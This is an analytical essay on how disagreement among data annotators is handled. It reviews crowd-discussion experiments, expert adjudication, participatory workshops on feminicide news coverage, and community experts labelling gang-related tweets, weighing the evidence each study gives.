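The review gives good grounds for thinking that all of this happens, but less evidence of how often. The researchers selected papers partly by keywords such as "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which favour critical work, and they looked for themes instead of measuring how many datasets have each problem.

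Their stronger claim is that the idea of ground truth rests on the "positivistic fallacy" of mistaking disagreement for noise. This doesn't follow from the fact that people make ground truth. People also made the rules of chess, and those rules still determine whether a move is legal. Likewise, a label can be correct under a scheme's rules even if critics think the rules are bad.

Munir and colleagues themselves assume that some questions have a right answer. They argue for annotators with lived experience partly because such people are more accurate, and they point out that confusing "yes" with "no" in a radiology report could be catastrophic.

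The review later makes a narrower claim, that for subjects such as safety, toxicity and identity the correct label is a distribution of people's experiences. This is more plausible, but a distribution is also a single ground truth. "Forty per cent of this pool find the post harmful" is either true or false, and the 2025 competition scored systems against facts of this kind. The percentage changes with the pool, and it answers a different question from "Does this post break our rule?" The real mistake is to present a vote count on one question as the answer to another.

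Even the review needed single labels, because every paper had to be included or excluded. At the title-and-abstract stage, a paper went forward if at least two of three reviewers voted for it, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus.

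## Does discussion make crowd workers' labels more accurate?

Discussion usually makes crowd workers more accurate on questions with a known answer, sometimes by a wide margin. Most experiments use such questions because researchers need an answer key to count correct labels. Contested questions, such as whether a joke about Roma neighbours is harmful, have no answer key, so the results apply to them only in part.

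Several of the experiments use the same task, in which a worker reads a sentence and decides whether it shows that a named person has lived in a named place. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes data for language research, wrote the official rules, and they are hard to guess from the question alone. A national politician counts as having lived in the country she serves, but a city official doesn't count as having lived in the city. Having a job in a place isn't enough, and workers must ignore anything they know from outside the sentence.

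These rules give each sentence a correct label, as the jury theorem requires, but workers who rely on common sense will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Reading one counter-argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used a simple form of argument in which the workers never meet. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, learned the rules and answered some test questions. Each then judged a sentence, and the software asked some of them to explain their answers in writing. It showed a later worker one of these explanations only if that worker had given the opposite answer, and then let them change their answer.

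An early version helped little, because almost as many workers gave up a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues then kept only workers whose practice explanations reached a certain grade on a readability formula, which gives higher grades to prose with longer words and sentences. This is a crude test of reasoning, but it worked on this task, and individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%.

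At equal cost, the complete method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for votes weighted by reliability, as in the Dawid-Skene model. The sentences were difficult ones that majorities often mislabel, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

### Turning disputes into categories

MicroTalk needs a rulebook, but requesters, the people who commission crowd work, often can't write a complete one even for simple concepts. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) describes a method that doesn't need one. Workers label the items, explain their answers where they disagree, and read one another's explanations. The system uses the disagreements to sort doubtful items into groups with related content, and the requester then decides how to label each group.

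In the social network's data, one such group might be the posts that hint at a prejudice without stating it. A children's app could mark the whole group harmful and a news archive could mark it harmless, without paying for new labels. A threshold on soft labels couldn't single out this group, because clear posts that tired annotators misread may have the same split of labels.

Chang and colleagues report high-quality labels, at a higher initial cost than ordinary crowd labelling. Their collaborative version was more accurate and cheaper than a version without collaboration. Writing explanations is apparently not enough, since Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2022) note in *In Search of Ambiguity* that only asking workers for justifications did not raise accuracy in the *Revolt* experiments.

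### Arguing back

In MicroTalk, a worker reads an argument by someone who doesn't know the worker's reasoning, and the worker can't reply. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) instead put two workers with different answers into a live text chat. Either could end the chat, and both could change their answers. If one of them still disagreed with a different worker, the software could arrange a chat between those two.

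Chen and colleagues trained workers to argue as well as label. They divided the rules into five parts, each with a short name that workers could cite, and had workers practise picking the best justification from a list. Only workers who answered every screening question correctly took part in the main experiment.

That experiment used 23 hard sentences about where people had lived, most of them from the MicroTalk study. Thirty-eight workers discussed seven or eight sentences each, while 12 others worked through all 23 in a rebuilt version of MicroTalk. Average individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with discussion and by 6.8 with MicroTalk's single counter-arguments, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Chen and colleagues report that ordinary voting on similar questions levels off at about 65% accuracy, however many workers take part.

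The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to reply. Workers in the chats also had fewer sentences to get through and earned 50 cents for each exchange instead of 5. They spent an average of 225 seconds on each chat, compared with 14 on a single counter-argument. Some of the extra accuracy may come from the extra time and money.

In a second test, twelve workers solved seven word puzzles adapted from the board game Codenames. They had to find a word related to at least one "positive" clue but to none of the "negative" ones. In a practice puzzle, the candidates were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". The answer was "card". Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, equivalent to one wrong answer in 84.

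Discussion suits puzzles like this unusually well, because a good explanation more or less settles the answer. Someone who chose "knot" only needs to be told that a knot is a unit of speed to see the mistake. An explanation also works when people lack background, as with the shed post, but not when they disagree about whether a sly joke counts as an attack.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether workers had learned anything they could use later. On new sentences that they judged alone, workers averaged 73.9% accuracy after discussions, 69.3% after single counter-arguments and 66.7% after neither. The differences favour discussion but were too small to rule out chance, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that discussing one item will improve the labels on many others.

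### Repairing the instructions first

Pradhan and colleagues pursued that goal more directly by looking for hard cases before labelling begins. Their method, Find-Resolve-Label, has three stages. First, workers read a draft instruction such as "Is there a dog in this image?" and search the web for pictures that would be hard to label under it. They give each picture a short tag, such as "toy dog". The requester then marks some of the examples "yes" or "no". Finally, other workers label the real data using instructions that include those decisions.

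Workers in this process can build on each other's examples, but they don't debate them. When they could see earlier workers' submissions, 93% of their examples were valid cases of ambiguity, compared with 60% when they searched alone. Only 15 workers tried each version.

Pradhan and colleagues tested labelling with 40 images and three questions about dogs. Each question had two possible intended meanings. Nine workers labelled images under each set of instructions, and the table gives their average accuracy. The instructions for the last column listed the tags of ambiguous examples with the requester's decisions.

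| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: animals that look like dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, statues and other objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

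The gains were largest where the intended meaning was least natural. With random examples, workers labelled only about 42% of the ambiguous images correctly on the second and third tasks, and a majority vote of all nine workers mislabelled these images. The samples were too small for significance tests, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the general pattern is plausible.

In the second task, an imaginary requester wanted software that avoids animals, and so counted wolves and foxes as dogs. Workers could not have discovered this by discussing the original question. The requester has to settle disputes about what the requester wants. Workers can also inform the people asking the questions. One worker submitted a chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned from it that the term also means a small breed. They then built the third question around the double meaning.

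### An experiment that let workers agree to differ

These methods are all meant to find one correct answer. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) also wanted to know which disagreements discussion can resolve. They recruited 316 American workers on Mechanical Turk for the main experiment and compared two tasks. In one, workers answered questions about where people had lived or died, based on 40 sentences from the MicroTalk data. In the other, workers judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, without being given a definition of sarcasm. The researchers picked 40 short reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two.

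The experiment had four stages, which started an hour apart and took about 15 minutes each:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether other people would agree. The software then formed groups of three in which exactly one member dissented on each disputed text.
2. The groups discussed their disputed texts in a written chat, under pseudonyms. Every member had to explain their label at least once.
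3. The groups chatted again. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and selected the causes of the disagreement from a list.
4. The members saw one another's final answers and wrote down why they thought the group had or hadn't agreed.

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if every group member ended up with the same label. They had promised a 50-cent bonus whenever a whole group gave the expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". But few texts had an expert answer, so they paid every group that agreed on a label.

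Dropouts made 110 of the 418 groups unusable. Of the remaining 308, 206 still had all three members and 102 had only two, with opposing views.

#### Accuracy on the sentences

Twenty-five of the sentences had a known answer. To test whether discussion mattered, Schaekermann and colleagues ran two smaller versions of the experiment without it. In one, 24 workers only reconsidered their labels. In the other, 26 workers did so after seeing who in their group had agreed and disagreed with them. Neither version improved significantly on workers' first answers, while the full discussion did better than the first answers and both alternatives. This is good evidence that workers benefited from each other's reasons, and not just from a second look or from learning that they were outnumbered.

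It is harder to say how much discussion improved accuracy. Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and they show the gain in a chart with significance tests instead of giving a percentage. They also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable". If workers used that option mainly on the hardest sentences, leaving those answers out would overstate the workers' accuracy.

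#### How often groups agreed

The study doesn't report the overall share of disputes that groups resolved on either task, but one of its tests implies a minimum. Among 136 groups of three, about half settled on the label that two members had chosen at the start. The published test statistic fits a count of either 63 or 73, so at least 46% of these groups reached agreement. The rest include groups that adopted the dissenter's label and groups that never agreed, in unknown proportions.

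Schaekermann and colleagues take this even split as evidence that their design discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. That interpretation seems too generous, because the result would be the same if nearly all the other groups had failed to agree and hardly any dissenters had persuaded anyone.

With other factors held equal, groups were slightly more likely to agree on the sarcasm task than on the sentence task, but the difference could easily be chance. This is surprising, because workers on the sentence task said the rules helped. One wrote that checking the definition "made the answer clear", while workers on the sarcasm task complained of a "lack of instruction on what constitutes a sarcastic review".

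#### Reasons for disagreeing

The list in the third stage gave six causes of disagreement and a space for others. The table shows how each cause related to the outcome. The last column covers only sentences that had a known answer and on which the group agreed.

| Cause | Meaning | Agreement | Correctness of the agreed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy definition | People define the concept differently | Less likely | No clear link |
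| Missing context | The text lacks necessary information | No clear link | More likely |
| Contradictory evidence | The text points both ways | Less likely | No clear link |
| Important details | Other people could easily miss something | No clear link | No clear link |
| Expertise needed | Someone with more experience might see more | No clear link | Less likely |
| Subjective case | The answer depends on personal taste | Less likely | No clear link |

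"Subjective case" was the cause most strongly linked to failure to agree. In a group of three, the odds of agreement roughly halved with each additional member who chose it. This fits the idea that discussion resolves confusion better than differences of taste. But workers chose the causes after their discussions, and people who have just failed to persuade each other may well decide the case is subjective. So the link is weaker evidence that a team could identify in advance which cases discussion won't resolve.

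The two tasks produced different kinds of dispute. After the discussions, 43% of workers on the sarcasm task blamed a fuzzy definition, compared with 28% on the sentence task. Just 4% of workers on the sarcasm task blamed missing context, compared with 24% on the sentence task.

Contrary to common advice about good discussions, groups in which one person wrote much more than another were more likely to agree than groups whose members wrote similar amounts, and more likely to be right when they did agree. Perhaps one member had often spotted the relevant rule and the others had little to add. Quiet members may also have given in, although that wouldn't explain why these groups were more often correct.

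### Agreement without an answer key

Researchers can check whether a group's agreed label was right for the sentences, but for the sarcastic reviews they can check only whether the group agreed. They also can't tell from the final labels why it agreed. One member may have noticed a clue that the others missed, which improves the label by anyone's standard. The group may instead have adopted one member's definition of sarcasm, which makes its labels more consistent but not more correct, or a dissenter may have given in to finish the task.

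The accuracy gains in *MicroTalk*, *Cicero* and the 2018 experiment show that people can correct each other when an outside standard, such as a rulebook, determines who is right. They don't show that discussion finds the right label for a contested concept. The results are therefore relevant to posts that a label scheme clearly covers, but they have little bearing on a dispute about what the scheme's rules should be.

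Studies of contested concepts therefore tend to measure something else, such as how far apart people's answers are. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separate two kinds of uncertainty. An item is ambiguous if individual annotators are unsure about it, and disputed if they are sure of different answers. Their method sends ambiguous items to someone who can add context and disputed items to a discussion group.

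To tell the two apart, annotators mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. Suppose that the scale for toxicity runs from 0 to 1. An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. For disagreement, the method takes the share of one annotator's range that overlaps with another's and subtracts the overlap expected by chance, which is about the width of the other range:

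agreement of A with B = (length of overlap ÷ width of A's range) − width of B's range

The disagreement score is the average of the annotators' agreement values, with the sign reversed. If one annotator marks the shed post from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 0.7 to 0.9, both are fairly sure, and the ambiguity score is only 0.2. Their ranges don't overlap, so agreement is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 and the disagreement score is 0.2. This post would be a candidate for discussion. If both mark it from 0.1 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.8. Their ranges overlap completely, so agreement is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the disagreement score is −0.2. These annotators don't need to discuss the post, but they might benefit from seeing the conversation in which it appeared.

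Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They showed annotators each comment along with the one it replied to. Small groups of workers discussed their differences and wrote guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Other workers then rated the comments with five such guidelines added to the instructions. The experiment therefore measured how the guidelines affected people who had not taken part in the discussions.

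In the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, added context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. In the most disputed tenth, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. Each figure is based on only five comments. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme on a second measurement, so some decline was likely even without the added context or guidelines. But the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity and the context did not significantly reduce disagreement in these groups, which suggests that the decline wasn't all chance.

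Across all 50 comments, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang suggest that some rules were too narrow and others too vague. For example, workers could still disagree about which comments were "condescending". When the researchers simulated the full method, which gave context or guidelines only for the items that seemed to need them, both kinds of uncertainty fell slightly on average, but again not significantly.

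Even a large fall in disagreement wouldn't have shown that the labels were better, because a rule to label every statement about policies as toxic might have produced just as much agreement.

### When experts settle a dispute

Using experts instead of crowd workers doesn't necessarily produce a reliable set of correct labels. For *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists separately classify 1,920 half-minute stretches of brain and body recordings by stage of sleep. The technologists disagreed on 29% of them. The researchers chose 30 disputed stretches for the three to discuss in person, a form of expert adjudication. The technologists had no time limit and could declare any case irresolvable.

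The technologists reached a unanimous decision on all 30 disputes. Their decisions often differed from the majority vote (kappa 0.54). Some disputes had causes that a conversation could obviously fix. For instance, the same signal looked different to each technologist because they had set their screens to different scales. In three cases, settling an earlier stretch of the recording automatically settled a later one.

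Other disputes arose because a stretch contained more than one stage of sleep and the technologists had to choose a single label. The researchers suspect that some of the ambiguity comes from forcing gradual transitions into fixed categories. They also cite specialists who hold that the true stage is unknown and that pooled expert opinion can only approximate it. If so, nobody can check whether the 30 unanimous labels were more accurate than the votes they replaced.

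For two of the three technologists, the answers they gave before discussion matched the final labels moderately well (kappas of 0.63 and 0.50), but the third's matched no better than chance (0.02). The third technologist may have misread the difficult recordings or given way more readily than the others.

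## How does an annotation workshop work?

In an annotation workshop, participants discuss the labels as well as the examples. The sleep technologists could argue about each recording, but they had to choose from a fixed list of sleep stages. Workshop participants read a few items, label them alone, compare answers in small groups and propose changes to the label scheme. The organisers revise the scheme before the next round.

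In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe such a process in unusual detail. Between December 2024 and October 2025, they worked with 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries to label good and bad reporting practices in news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The organisers hoped to use the dataset to design or test software that points out harmful wording to journalists, but they left open whether anyone should build it.

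### The draft label scheme

The organisers wrote a first label scheme in English, based on published guidelines for journalists, and translated it into Spanish and Portuguese. Good practices included describing the killer's act in the active voice ("he killed his wife") and giving a helpline number. Bad practices included blaming the victim, using sensational language and quoting a neighbour who says the killer was a good father. Annotators also rated each article's overall quality from 1 to 7.

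The guidelines conflicted on whether to print victims' names. Some news organisations name victims to honour them. Korean media usually withhold names to protect the family's privacy, and naming the dead is taboo for the Apache and some Aboriginal Australian peoples. A worldwide rule that naming the victim is good practice would therefore be wrong in some places, so the organisers presented their draft as open to changes from participants.

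### From the first workshop to individual annotation

The first workshop took place online in December 2024. Of 113 people who registered, 50 attended, and 60% of them spoke Spanish, 32% English and 8% Portuguese. After short talks on AI and annotation, participants split into rooms of five to ten people who shared a language. Each person read and labelled one to three articles alone, and then the group discussed the answers. In one room, participants found six problems in a sample article that the organisers had missed when they labelled it.

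The researchers recorded the discussions, sorted the comments by theme and revised the task. Participants had pointed out that photographs can also frame a killing in a harmful way, so the researchers added images to the material to be labelled. They also added a category for the passive voice when it excuses the perpetrator, which participants said was common in Spanish-language news. For example, the headline "Woman found dead after argument" doesn't mention that someone killed her.

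The workshop also exposed a fault in the translation. The English scheme gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women, so English and Spanish speakers were working from different examples.

Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, partly because countries document crimes differently. To discuss such questions, the organisers held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants in May 2025, and in English, with 14 participants in July. They chose this over taking a majority vote or deciding themselves.

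Each group had a preparatory meeting about the project's aims, time commitment and pay, then a two-hour workshop a few weeks later. At one participant's suggestion, people sent in recent articles from their own regions before the workshop. The organisers reduced each room to three to five people and grouped participants by country or region. They asked everyone to imagine a journalist using AI to revise an article, and to write down their hopes and fears. Some participants worried that AI would make all stories sound alike. One hoped that creating the dataset would teach people enough about news coverage to make the AI system unnecessary.

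After the workshops, 18 Spanish speakers and 10 English speakers labelled articles individually. Each completed between 1 and 60 articles, with an average of 15.5. They could ask questions and propose further changes through a group chat, a weekly video meeting and a shared notice board. When they noticed that the dataset contained few examples of good reporting, they looked for more.

Of the 45 people in the second round, 28 became regular annotators. Gao and colleagues don't treat the drop as a failure, because they think participants should choose how much of such demanding work to take on. The totals imply that only about 16 people attended both rounds of workshops, so most of the second-round participants were new, and more than a third of the second-round participants never applied the scheme they had helped to revise. The dataset's labels therefore come from 28 people using rules that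 a larger, changing group had shaped, and it would be wrong to describe the labels as an agreement among all 79 workshop participants.

### How a machete changed a definition

One discussion in the Spanish workshop shows how a label can change. In the room for the Caribbean, participants read a Cuban article about the killing of a 17-year-old mother who lived in a *batey*. One participant didn't know the word, and another explained that it means a small, usually poor settlement or the shared space at its centre. The article reported that the victim's former husband had allegedly struck her several times with a machete.

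The participant who had asked about *batey* had labelled the machete detail as sensational language. The scheme also had a category for "othering", meaning language that presents people as a different and usually worse kind of person, but this participant had used it mainly for remarks that were openly about culture.

A second participant, who works with survivors of violence, said knowing the type of weapon was useful in her work. A blade means the attacker came close, which can suggest earlier harassment or surveillance. But she thought a news report needed only to say "bladed weapon".

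A third participant, from Puerto Rico, argued that the detail also has class connotations. When a report mentions both a machete and a poor settlement, readers conclude that everyone who lives there is violent. The participant said that guns don't have the same association, although almost all the feminicides recorded in Puerto Rico in 2023 and 2024 involved firearms.

The first participant then recalled how respectfully the press in Chile had covered killings in upper-class families, and decided that the machete detail was othering as well as sensational. The participant proposed changing the definition to cover such cases, and the organisers revised the category accordingly.

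Separate answers would have shown that someone found the sentence sensational, but not that the scheme lacked a way to record what the Puerto Rican participant saw in it. The exchange is weaker evidence that discussion can settle a conflict of values, because all three participants already thought the detail did harm and differed mainly over what kind. A court reporter might have defended the detail as a plain fact of the case. The new definition is also harder to apply, because annotators need to know what a machete suggests about the people in a particular place.

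### Tactical consensus

Gao and colleagues aimed for what they call a tactical consensus, a working agreement that participants negotiate so that a particular technology can use the labels in a particular context. Participants don't have to believe that the labels would be correct in every context. For example, someone could accept the rule about machetes for a dataset of Latin American news while believing that a police report should always name the weapon.

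Once a group has decided what counts as othering, a vote among later annotators can help catch mistakes in applying the rule. But people outside the group may still have no reason to accept the rule.

Gao and colleagues also describe a riskier idea, tactical consensus, which is agreement on the most politically useful way to annotate for a specific goal. Activists who want to hold newspapers to account may find a broad definition of othering useful, while an editor who wants a writing aid may need a narrow one. Unless the dataset's creators state whose goal it serves, the editor could easily mistake a definition chosen for campaigning for a general standard.

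The Spanish speakers reached working agreements more easily than the English speakers. Most of them came from Latin America, where countries differ greatly but share much of their history and culture. There were enough of them to form rooms for a single country, such as Mexico, or for a region, such as Central America. In the Mexican room, participants discussed an article that repeatedly mentioned the victim's work as an escort but went from calling her killer a "client" to calling him a "banker". They all knew how the Mexican press writes about sex work and drug trafficking, so they could quickly move on to discussing which labels were missing. They proposed recording what an article says about the perpetrator, including his occupation.

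The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. With fourteen people in rooms of three to five, there were only three or four rooms, so each had to cover a whole continent or more. Participants spent much of their time explaining local differences, such as whether reports use the term feminicide, "honour killings" or dowry deaths. One participant from Egypt pointed out that reports in English, written by younger journalists for Western readers, are usually more progressive than Arabic reports from the same region. Participants could learn from these comparisons, but still had no basis for choosing a shared rule.

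Gao and colleagues conclude that organisers need to decide which shared experience matters for the data. For news reports, they think it is knowledge of a place, and that language is only a rough substitute. This is plausible, but the two workshops also differed in size and in the mix of people who came, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of geography.

The researchers also acknowledge that their participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The workshops therefore don't show how the method would work with people who disagree about whether the press has a problem at all. The researchers also didn't compare the resulting labels with majority-vote labels or measure how often annotators agreed. Some disagreement clearly remained, because two participants later offered to study it in the finished annotations. The study is good evidence that discussion can reveal gaps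 in a label scheme, but not that the final labels are more accurate or more consistent.

### A trained team that meets every week

A few hours in a workshop may not be enough for a difficult annotation scheme. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, instead hired two groups of four annotators for ten weeks. The annotators labelled 11,973 comments from news websites for six qualities that may help or hinder conversation between people who disagree: reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, alienation and moral outrage.

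The researchers first tested their definitions in two studies, each with 40 participants recruited through the website Prolific. In the first study, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities tested. In the second, after the researchers had refined the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. Better definitions can apparently raise agreement somewhat even when annotators never talk to each other.

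A staffing agency then supplied candidates for the long project, and the researchers interviewed them, asking them to think aloud as they labelled examples. Those hired attended three 90-minute training sessions. They labelled examples separately, discussed where they differed and suggested changes to the definitions. The researchers revised the definitions during training and did not change them afterwards.

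During the main annotation work, each group met a researcher online every week. The researcher reported how closely the members had agreed and went through difficult examples with them. As the annotators became more confident, the meetings were used mainly to give feedback and check how everyone was coping with the material.

The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare the team's agreement with that of crowd workers on an earlier dataset of similar size. The crowd workers had used a template and could not exchange views with the researchers. Reasoning appears in the results as "constructive", and compassion as "empathy".

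| Quality | Earlier crowd workers | Trained team |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | No data | 0.489 |

The average gain across the five comparable qualities is large, at 0.248, but discussion is only one possible cause. The researchers selected annotators for their English and their ability to explain decisions, trained them, and kept them on the same task for weeks. Annotators also learned from the weekly scores when they disagreed with their colleagues, which may have encouraged them to conform.

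The annotators were also alike in ways that probably raised agreement. The seven who completed a background survey all lived in or around Minneapolis and Saint Paul and had university degrees. Six described themselves as liberal, and the seventh preferred not to say. One said it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. If the whole team misread conservative commenters in the same way, its agreement would rise and its labels would get worse. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out that alpha measures how well annotators align, not how good their labels are.

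The annotators said that hearing how others read a comment helped them, but some thought the researchers had fixed the definitions too early. One wrote that annotators had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on. This is a problem for later users of the dataset, because the published definitions may be the ones from the end of training, while the labels partly reflect working rules that the groups developed in their meetings.

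### Reading posts with people from the neighbourhood

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues chose annotators who could explain their reasoning and then trained them. At Columbia University, the researchers' social work students knew how to analyse texts but could not understand many of the posts, so the researchers turned to young people from Chicago who could.

*Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) describes a project that began with tweets by a 17-year-old gang member, who died in 2014, and by the people she talked to online. The project aimed to build software to help violence-prevention workers notice threats, or grief that might turn into revenge. Two young men from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence first explained about 800 tweets in writing, and the social work team used their explanations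 to draw up 26 categories.

The young men, the social workers and the data scientists then met to discuss the results. The young men explained unfamiliar expressions, and the data scientists asked why the team had labelled particular tweets as aggression or grief. Afterwards the social work team reduced the 26 categories to aggression, grief and "other". Two students who applied these three labels reached a kappa of 0.62.

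Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, report that the two formerly gang-involved young men they hired did not think of themselves as experts. The men left important facts out of their explanations because they assumed everybody knew them. The researchers therefore had them annotate alongside people who didn't know the subject, which helped the men see what needed explaining.

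The experts' explanations could change a label in either direction. One tweet appeared to be about a real killing, but the experts recognised it as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Annotators who didn't know the song would probably have labelled the tweet as aggression. A clapping-hands emoji looks friendly to most readers but can refer to a shooting. The experts sometimes disagreed because each had his own experience of the city's gangs. Frey and colleagues concluded that a post may not have a single right reading, and worried that two experts were too few to represent a community.

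In the routine that followed, two trained students interpreted each tweet. If they disagreed, one of the young men or a researcher chose the better interpretation. This saves the experts' time, but it has a serious weakness, because nobody refers a post to an expert if both students miss the same clue.

A later set of 1,851 tweets with pictures shows how much that can matter. For *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018), two students and two community experts labelled every tweet for aggression, loss and substance use, so the researchers could compare the groups. The students had weeks of training. The experts were a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work there. The researchers gave them no definitions of the three categories because they wanted to learn how the experts would define them.

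In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) measured how closely the labels matched. In the table, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means none. The last row compares the two groups' combined labels.

| Annotators compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two community experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
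| Students and experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The groups largely agreed about loss and substance use. The students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggression, and the experts 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students didn't.

Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. In interviews after the labelling, the experts explained that making a gang's sign upwards shows support, while making it downwards shows disrespect. Gestures had no significant effect on whether the students saw aggression or on whether they disagreed with each other, so an expert who reviewed only the pictures the students disagreed on would have missed many of these cases. Patton and colleagues think that adding more students would probably not have helped.

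A majority vote would also have discarded many of the experts' labels. Blandfort and colleagues report that at least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority did so in only 185. For loss, at least one annotator saw it in 397 tweets and a majority in 308.

The experts were not necessarily right about every other tweet. They admitted to some wrong clicks and disagreed with each other about aggression quite often. Patton and colleagues also suggest that the two groups feared different mistakes. If the experts overlook a threat, someone they know may die, so they may prefer to label too many tweets as aggressive. The students may have been reluctant to apply a label that reinforces stereotypes about young Black people. Explaining hand signs would not remove that difference, because it is about how much evidence is enough to label a tweet aggressive.

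Agreement was much higher in a separate set of the project's tweets. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) reports kappas of 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss on 3,000 tweets, before anyone had settled the disputes. The annotators were social work researchers who had studied these gangs and could ask local young people questions. Their shared knowledge probably helped them agree. But the two students both missed the meaning of the gestures, so even a kappa of 0.94 doesn't show that residents would read the tweets the same way.

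### Choices for an organiser

Organisers must decide whom to invite, and a narrow group can be reasonable. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,022 online posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili for violence against women and gender minorities. They worked with civil society groups and recruited only women who were native speakers from the regions concerned, because the targets of abuse often judge it differently from the majority. They accept that a group of one gender will miss some perspectives. A narrow group suits a dataset meant to record how the people affected see the posts, but is less suitable for setting a platform's general rules, which also bind people who weren't invited.

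The organiser also has to decide what participants may change, and until when. The ALTO researchers set the main categories themselves but met the annotators after each of the first two batches, which together made up just under a fifth of the posts. The meetings revealed that the scheme had no rule for posts that insult a man with a slur for women. The group decided that such posts are "gendered" but usually not gender-based violence, because they don't target a woman or a gender minority. It made an exception for extreme slurs that would probably distress women who read them. The annotators then relabelled earlier posts under the new rule.

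Early meetings like these reduce relabelling, but Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that annotators were still finding problems with the definitions weeks after training ended. An organiser could allow changes to the scheme on a few fixed dates and number each version, so that users know which rules produced which labels.

A facilitator can affect the scheme as much as any participant. In the European room of Gao and colleagues' English workshop, participants discussed a murder trial report that described the killing at length. One participant wanted a new label for excessive detail. Another also found the article sensational but, as a researcher, valued the details because they revealed a pattern of control and abuse. The facilitator suggested that "sensational" describes the quality of information and "excessive" the quantity, and that the scheme seemed to need both.

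The distinction was useful, and the participants may well have welcomed it. But with a second label, annotators still have to decide how much detail is too much and what to do when a paragraph is both gruesome and informative. A facilitator keen to finish can easily turn an open question into a new category. Gao and colleagues invited some participants to run rooms themselves, which at least kept the organisers from guiding every discussion.

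Someone must also declare when the group has agreed. In the ALTO project, an expert for each language settled the remaining disputes between two annotators. Even after the meetings and the revised rules, the overall alphas for the main type of harm were only 0.54 for Arabic, 0.53 for French and 0.47 for Swahili, so the experts still had many disputes to settle. When annotators relabelled a post, Zhang and colleagues kept the latest answer, which makes the dataset consistent but doesn't record how the new rule changed people's answers.

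Gao and colleagues describe no vote or formal approval of their revised scheme. The researchers studied the transcripts, identified common points and wrote the changes, and participants could propose more during the individual work. This is practical with dozens of people in several countries, but it lets the researchers decide what the group agreed on. Sending everyone the new definitions with a deadline for objections would be an easy safeguard.

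Pay can help or hinder careful discussion. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues paid $15 an hour for 17 hours a week, and later raised one group to $18. If everyone worked full hours, wages came to $20,000 to $22,500 before bonuses, or less than $2 per comment, not counting the researchers' time. But annotators had to label at least 30 comments an hour, which left two minutes for each comment and 20 seconds for each of its six qualities. The higher-paid group had to label at least 40. Bonuses at the end also rewarded those who had contributed most. Such rules discourage annotators from stopping to think about hard cases outside the meetings.

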